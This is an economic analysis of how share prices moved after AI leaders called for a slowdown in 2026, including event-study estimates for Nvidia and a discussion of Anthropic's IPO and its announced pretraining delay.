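The firm's investments would not all benefit from the same policy. It bought OpenAI shares in 2023 and backed Mistral the same year. In 2024 it invested in Musk's xAI, in Cursor and in Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory co-founded by Ilya Sutskever, who later signed the employees' statement on pacing. Andreessen also sits on Meta's board. Most of the model companies on this list are behind the leaders and would have time to catch up if a limit applied only to the leaders. The firm has a clearer interest in opposing rules on open-weight models, which Mistral publishes.

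Techdirt is openly hostile to both men. It calls their support for "little tech" hollow, given Andreessen's seat at Meta, and concludes that they mainly wanted access to power. Their business also gives them a more ordinary reason to dislike delay. A venture fund usually has to return money to its own investors within about ten years. A stake that triples in five years earns about 25 per cent a year, but one that takes seven years to triple earns only 17 per cent. The start-up is worth just as much in the end, but the fund's record looks worse and its managers may struggle to raise the next fund. Any venture investor feels this pressure, including David Sacks, who told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own if they wanted to.

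### Backers of Anthropic and OpenAI

Nvidia's investments seem to conflict with its chief executive's speeches. *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown* (Sunil, 2026) links to a 13 September report that Nvidia was considering investing $10 billion in Anthropic's stock-market listing. The report came a day after Amodei called for a slower pace and two days before Jensen Huang told the Dreamforce audience to run as fast as they could. Anthropic shares would give Nvidia some protection if a slowdown made model companies more profitable. But $10 billion is less than a tenth of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue, so the investment would not change where its business interests lie in the debate.

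Altman told Fortune, in an interview published on the day of Amodei's essay, that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026. Tiarsmith (2026), in *Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft Rise While Nvidia Falls*, quotes him as saying that with so much happening on safety it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". The Japanese company SoftBank, one of OpenAI's biggest investors, would have to wait longer for an easy way to sell its shares. Altman may have given up something for safety, but AI shares had already been under pressure for a while, and companies often postpone a listing in a weak market.

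Some investors have supported restraint. Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute and signed its pause letter in 2023. Signing was only partly against his financial interest, because Anthropic's models were then weaker than GPT-4 and the pause would mainly have held back OpenAI. It was similarly unclear whether Musk signed against his own interest. But Tallinn had also donated to AI risk research for years, which brought him no shares.

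### A fund that owns both sides

Most people who own shares do so through funds that hold hundreds of companies. A slowdown can make one of those companies richer and still lose the fund money overall.

A fund might own 1 per cent of a model company worth $1.4 trillion and 1 per cent of a chip maker worth $5 trillion. If a slowdown raised the model company's value by 10 per cent and lowered the chip maker's by 5 per cent, the fund would gain $1.4 billion on the first holding and lose $2.5 billion on the second, a net loss of $1.1 billion. A founder whose wealth is all in the model company would become richer, so the two could disagree about the slowdown even if they held the same views about AI.

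In September 2026, Nvidia was in every broad index fund, while Anthropic was still private. An ordinary fund therefore bore the full loss on its Nvidia shares when they fell, but could share in any gain at Anthropic only through companies that owned stakes in it, such as Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet.

A diversified owner may also have reasons to favour a slowdown. An owner of several model companies profits when they compete less fiercely. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu (2018), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, found that American air fares rose on routes where competing airlines came to share more of the same owners, though other economists dispute the result. A fund that owns a slice of the whole economy would also suffer from an AI disaster wherever it happened. Suppose chip makers are 15 per cent of the fund and a slowdown cuts their value by 5 per cent.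 The fund loses 0.75 per cent. If the slowdown also makes a disaster that would wipe out 30 per cent of the fund one percentage point less likely, the expected gain is 0.3 per cent. The slowdown would have to reduce the chance of that disaster by at least 2.5 points to offset the loss.

A fund that dislikes what Anthropic is doing can do little except sell, because the company's founders hold a narrow majority of the votes on most matters.

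### Monday, 14 September

Amodei published his essay on a Saturday, so American investors first traded on it on Monday. Nvidia closed down 3.3 per cent according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026), or 3.4 per cent according to Choe's *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (2026). The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by 0.5 per cent, but more of its members rose than fell.

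| Company | Business | Change | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | AI processors | −3.3% or −3.4% | Close |
| AMD | AI processors | −4% | Close |
| Micron and Sandisk | Memory and storage | About −5% | Close |
| SK Hynix | Memory | More than −6% | Close, Seoul |
| SoftBank | Investor in OpenAI | −10.7% | Tokyo |
| Alphabet | Cloud, models, search | Almost +2% | Morning |
| Microsoft | Cloud, software | +1.6% | Morning |
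| Meta | Social media, models | About +1.4% | Morning |
| Amazon | Cloud, retail | About −1.6% | Morning |
| Autodesk | Design software | +7.8% | End of day |
| Intuit | Tax and accounting software | +5.5% | End of day |

*Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) gives the morning figures for the four giants, which need some care because the market changed a good deal during the day. AMD was down by at least 5 per cent in the morning and recovered to a 4 per cent loss. The Nasdaq composite, an index with many technology companies, was down by 1.3 per cent at one point and finished down by less than half that.

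Alphabet and Meta probably kept their morning gains. They are the largest companies in the communication services sector, which Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) lists as the day's best performer. The sector rose by 2.79 per cent, more than either company had gained in the morning. Microsoft's result can't be inferred in the same way from the technology sector's 1.67 per cent fall, because that sector also includes Nvidia.

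The summary at the top of Tiarsmith's article reports larger moves after the calls for a slowdown, with Meta up 7 per cent and Nvidia down 8 per cent. The article itself gives these as changes over the past week, most of which came before Amodei had published anything.

### Taking the market out of Nvidia's fall

Nvidia's shares might have fallen that Monday without any essay, because the whole market fell. Economists use an event study to separate the two. The abnormal return is the part of a share's change that the movement of the market does not explain:

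abnormal return = actual return − (alpha + beta × market return)

Beta measures how far a share usually moves when the market moves by 1 per cent, and alpha is its usual return on a day when the market doesn't move. An analyst estimates both from perhaps 120 to 250 trading days before the event. Over a single day alpha is close to zero, so it is safe to leave it out here. With an assumed beta of 1.7 and a market fall of 0.5 per cent, the sum for Nvidia is

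−3.3 − (0 + 1.7 × −0.5) = −3.3 + 0.85 = −2.45 per cent.

The market accounts for about a quarter of the fall. The estimate doesn't depend much on the assumed beta, since a beta of 1 gives −2.8 per cent and a beta of 2.5 gives −2.05 per cent.

This method is less reliable for Nvidia than for most companies because Nvidia is so large that its own fall lowers the index. If Nvidia makes up 8 per cent of the S&P 500, it caused about half of the index's fall that day, and the rest of the market fell by about 0.26 per cent. Using that figure instead of the index's fall, with the same beta, gives an abnormal return of about −2.9 per cent.

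A bigger weakness is that shares often move for no obvious reason. If Nvidia's daily abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, a move of at least 2.45 per cent in either direction happens on about one day in five. Nobody could be confident from Nvidia's price alone that the essay had any effect.

It is also unclear what investors expected, because different expectations can produce the same fall in a share price. Nvidia's value would fall by about 2.5 per cent if investors came to think that a slowdown that would cut that value by a quarter had become ten percentage points more likely. It would fall by the same amount if they came to think that a slowdown that would cut it by half had become five points more likely.

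### Oil, interest rates or regulation

Other news that Monday was bad for shares. An attack had closed an important Saudi oil pipeline, and Brent crude came close to $110 a barrel. The interest rate on ten-year US government debt briefly reached 5 per cent for the first time in nearly three years. According to Xinhua, traders saw an 88 per cent chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that Wednesday.

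High oil prices and interest rates don't explain why chip makers fell while software companies rose. Higher rates usually hurt software shares too, because much of a software company's expected profit is years away. Autodesk and Intuit had fallen earlier because investors feared competition from AI, so they stood to gain if AI improved more slowly. The contrast between the two groups is much better evidence than Nvidia's fall alone that investors were reacting to the essay.

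Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, gave Roytburg an explanation that also covers Alphabet and Microsoft. If progress slowed, he said, the cloud companies would "just all stop building data centers" and keep earning money from the ones they had. Their sales could keep rising while their spending fell. Amazon's cash flow surged similarly when it built fewer warehouses after the pandemic. But Amazon's shares fell that morning, which doesn't fit this explanation, though they fell much less than the chip makers' shares.

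Dan Ives, a technology analyst, disagreed with Luria about spending. He argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, software companies, Meta and other developers would use the time to catch up. Investors who believed him would buy Meta, but they would have no reason to sell Nvidia, because Meta would still be buying chips. The fall in chip shares therefore fits Luria's account better, though both accounts could be true of Meta.

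Investors may also have feared regulation more than a voluntary slowdown. The two fears are hard to tell apart because Amodei had asked for both. Strict rules on frontier models would hurt every company that builds them, including Alphabet and Meta, but shares in both companies rose, which is a reason to doubt that regulation was the main worry. Trump used social media that day to reject new rules, and the market recovered some of its losses. But oil prices also eased around midday, which could explain the recovery instead.

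SoftBank's fall is the hardest to interpret because its shareholders learned over one weekend that Altman supported a slower pace and that OpenAI's listing would be delayed. Either piece of news could have made them sell.

Luria doubted that a slowdown was under way, since no lab had announced a moratorium on training. Tiarsmith likewise notes that no company had changed its development plans. Monday's share prices reflected the possibility of a slowdown, and Nvidia's sales kept growing through the autumn.

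### Who investors thought would pay

Investors mostly marked down the companies whose accounts suggested they had the most to lose. According to the accelerator effect, ASML, which makes chip-making machines, should lose more than its customer TSMC. The News International reports that ASML's shares fell by 6 per cent and TSMC's by 1.2 per cent. Sunil reports that shares in Siemens Energy and Schneider Electric, which sell equipment for power and data centres, also fell.

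Memory makers fit this pattern less well. They can also sell to phone and computer manufacturers, but shares in SK Hynix and Micron fell further than Nvidia's. Perhaps investors doubted that phone makers would pay close to what AI companies had been paying.

These are investors' first guesses, made within hours, and they cover only companies with listed shares. Nobody could see on Monday how the value of Anthropic, OpenAI or a coding start-up waiting for a better model had changed.

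### Anthropic's first days of trading

Anthropic went public on 19 November in the largest initial public offering on record. It sold shares at $83 each, and the Associated Press puts the proceeds at $81 billion.

If Amodei's September essay was meant to make the company look more valuable before the sale, it did not obviously succeed. 虎嗅网's *ANT终将奔向10万亿* (2026) reports that the valuation investors discussed fell from about $2 trillion in September to $1.5 trillion in October, and that by 10 November some investors were discussing $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion. It attributes the fall to the company's enormous spending on computing power and its slower sales growth. The essay might still have kept the valuation from falling further, but nobody can check this.

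Anthropic's shares rose briefly, then fell. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*, reports a 9 per cent fall on the morning of 24 November. The lowest price that week was $73.85. The shares then recovered quickly, rising 10.98 per cent on Friday 27 November, their best day until then, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026).

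### The day of the delay

On Monday 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next models by at least six weeks. Nolan reports that the shares rose roughly 7 per cent when the market opened. They closed up 15.86 per cent, at $106.45. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026) gives gains of 0.65 per cent for the S&P 500 and 1.45 per cent for the Nasdaq composite.

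Some reporters attributed the rise in share prices to AI companies' caution. 김 (2026), in *AI 개발 늦추겠다는데 주가는 폭등*, treats the rise as a sign that investors now judge AI companies on safety and reliability as well as performance. 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, reports the view that stronger safety measures had raised trust in Anthropic, but also thinks bargain hunters were buying shares that had just been trading below the offer price.

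*Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a case in which the delay hardly matters. Over the weekend, people in the industry passed around rumours that Anthropic's AI could break RSA-2048, an encryption standard that protects much of the internet. On Monday, Reuters reported that the company was planning an announcement about encryption.

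| Explanation | Pattern to expect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Investors valued the delay | A rise once the essay was out | Up about 7% at the open, but also up 11% on Friday, before the essay |
| Encryption rumours | Security companies rise too, and Anthropic falls back if the result is modest | Palo Alto Networks up 10.1% and Cloudflare up 11.9%, but Anthropic held its gains on Tuesday |
| Bargain hunting | A rise that starts before the essay, with heavy trading | Gains on Friday, and 2.3 times Friday's trading volume on Monday |
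| Recovery in AI shares | Other AI companies rise | Micron up 6.7%, Alphabet up 7.4% after praise for its new model, Nvidia up 1.4% |

The encryption result, which Anthropic published on Monday evening, turned out to be modest. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, explains that it only slightly weakens the mathematics behind two standards meant to resist future quantum computers. Present-day security was not at risk. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets*, reports that the shares were still strong the next morning. Investors who had bought on the rumour should have been selling by then, unless they took even the modest result as a sign of what Anthropic's unreleased models could do.

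The size of the rise is another reason to doubt that the delay explains much of it. By 정's figures, Anthropic's market value grew by $190 billion in a day, almost three years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. A six-week delay to a model that no customer has seen could hardly be worth that much, even to investors who care a great deal about safety, unless they believed the delay revealed something lasting about how Anthropic was run.

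Four plausible causes occurred over the same long weekend, so we can't tell how much each one moved the share price. I would read the evidence the same way if the headline had said the opposite.

### Five returns are too few

An event study can't do much to resolve this, because Anthropic had hardly any trading history. Its closing price had only five full daily changes between the listing and 30 November, with Thanksgiving in the middle.

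The uncertainty in an estimated beta is roughly

standard error = *s* / (*m* × √(*n* − 1)),

where *s* is the share's own daily variation, *m* is the market's and *n* is the number of days. If *s* is 6 per cent and *m* is 2 per cent, five days give a standard error of 1.5. With so few observations, a 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 3.2 standard errors each way. An estimate of 1.7 would therefore mean that beta was somewhere between about −3 and 6.5. With 250 days of the same data, the interval would run from about 1.3 to 2.1.

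Anthropic's actual trading was just as erratic. *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles* (Moadel, 2026) reports that its shares fell on 23 November while the S&P 500 was up about 4 per cent. Based on that day alone, its beta would be negative. On 27 November its shares rose almost seven times as much as the index.

The missing beta makes little difference to the result for 30 November, because the market barely moved. A beta of 1.7 gives an abnormal return of about 14.8 per cent, and even a beta of 6.8 leaves more than 11 per cent unexplained. The more important gap is the lack of a measure of how much Anthropic's shares move on an ordinary day. A 15 per cent move would be extraordinary for a company with a stable share price, but much less so for one whose shares had dropped 9 per cent on Tuesday morning and gained 11 per cent on Friday.

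New shares are often this unstable, partly because few of them are available to trade. Anthropic sold a little under a billion shares in its offering, and about a third of that number was traded on 30 November alone. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, mentions 180-day lock-ups, agreements that stop early holders from selling. During a lock-up, a fairly small group of enthusiastic buyers can raise the price a lot.

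Chip shares rose this time, after falling in September. Nvidia dropped by more than 2 per cent early in the day but finished higher, and an index of chip makers gained 2.7 per cent. CoreWeave rose by 23 per cent in the week to 2 December. Investors evidently did not expect one company's six-week delay to reduce orders much, and Anthropic's spending commitments had not changed. Amodei had also asked that day for a law to slow the whole industry. Investors either thought Congress was unlikely to pass it or thought it too mild to matter to suppliers.

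### Whether the rise made the delay cheap

Anthropic's owners became much richer on the day it announced the delay, which makes the delay look like less of a sacrifice. A founder with 1 per cent of the company would have gained $1.9 billion on paper.

However, the relevant share price is the one Anthropic's leaders expected when they decided. In the earlier example, an observer who was 60 per cent sure of Amodei's sincerity became 88 per cent sure after an expensive delay, because there was only a 10 per cent chance that a strategic executive would order one. If executives could count on a jump in the share price, that chance might be 30 per cent, and the observer should be only 71 per cent sure.

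Anthropic's leaders probably couldn't count on the share price rising when they announced the November delay. Investors had sold AI shares in September when Amodei called for a slowdown, and Anthropic's own shares had been below their offer price only days before the announcement. Its leaders had at least as much reason to fear a further fall as to hope for a rise. Lock-ups also prevented many insiders from selling immediately, although Moadel reports that the chief financial officer sold $75 million of stock. The rise therefore only slightly weakens the delay as evidence. The doubt about whether Anthropic had a training run ready to postpone weakens it more.

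The next delay will be harder to interpret, because every AI executive has now seen a company announce one and its shares rise 16 per cent in a day. Whatever the real cause of that rise, it gives a strategic executive more reason to announce a delay. By the middle of May 2027, Anthropic will have about 120 days of returns from which to estimate a beta, and the 180-day lock-ups will be ending. If Anthropic then announced another delay on a day without rumours, investors' reaction would be far better evidence of what they think caution costs.
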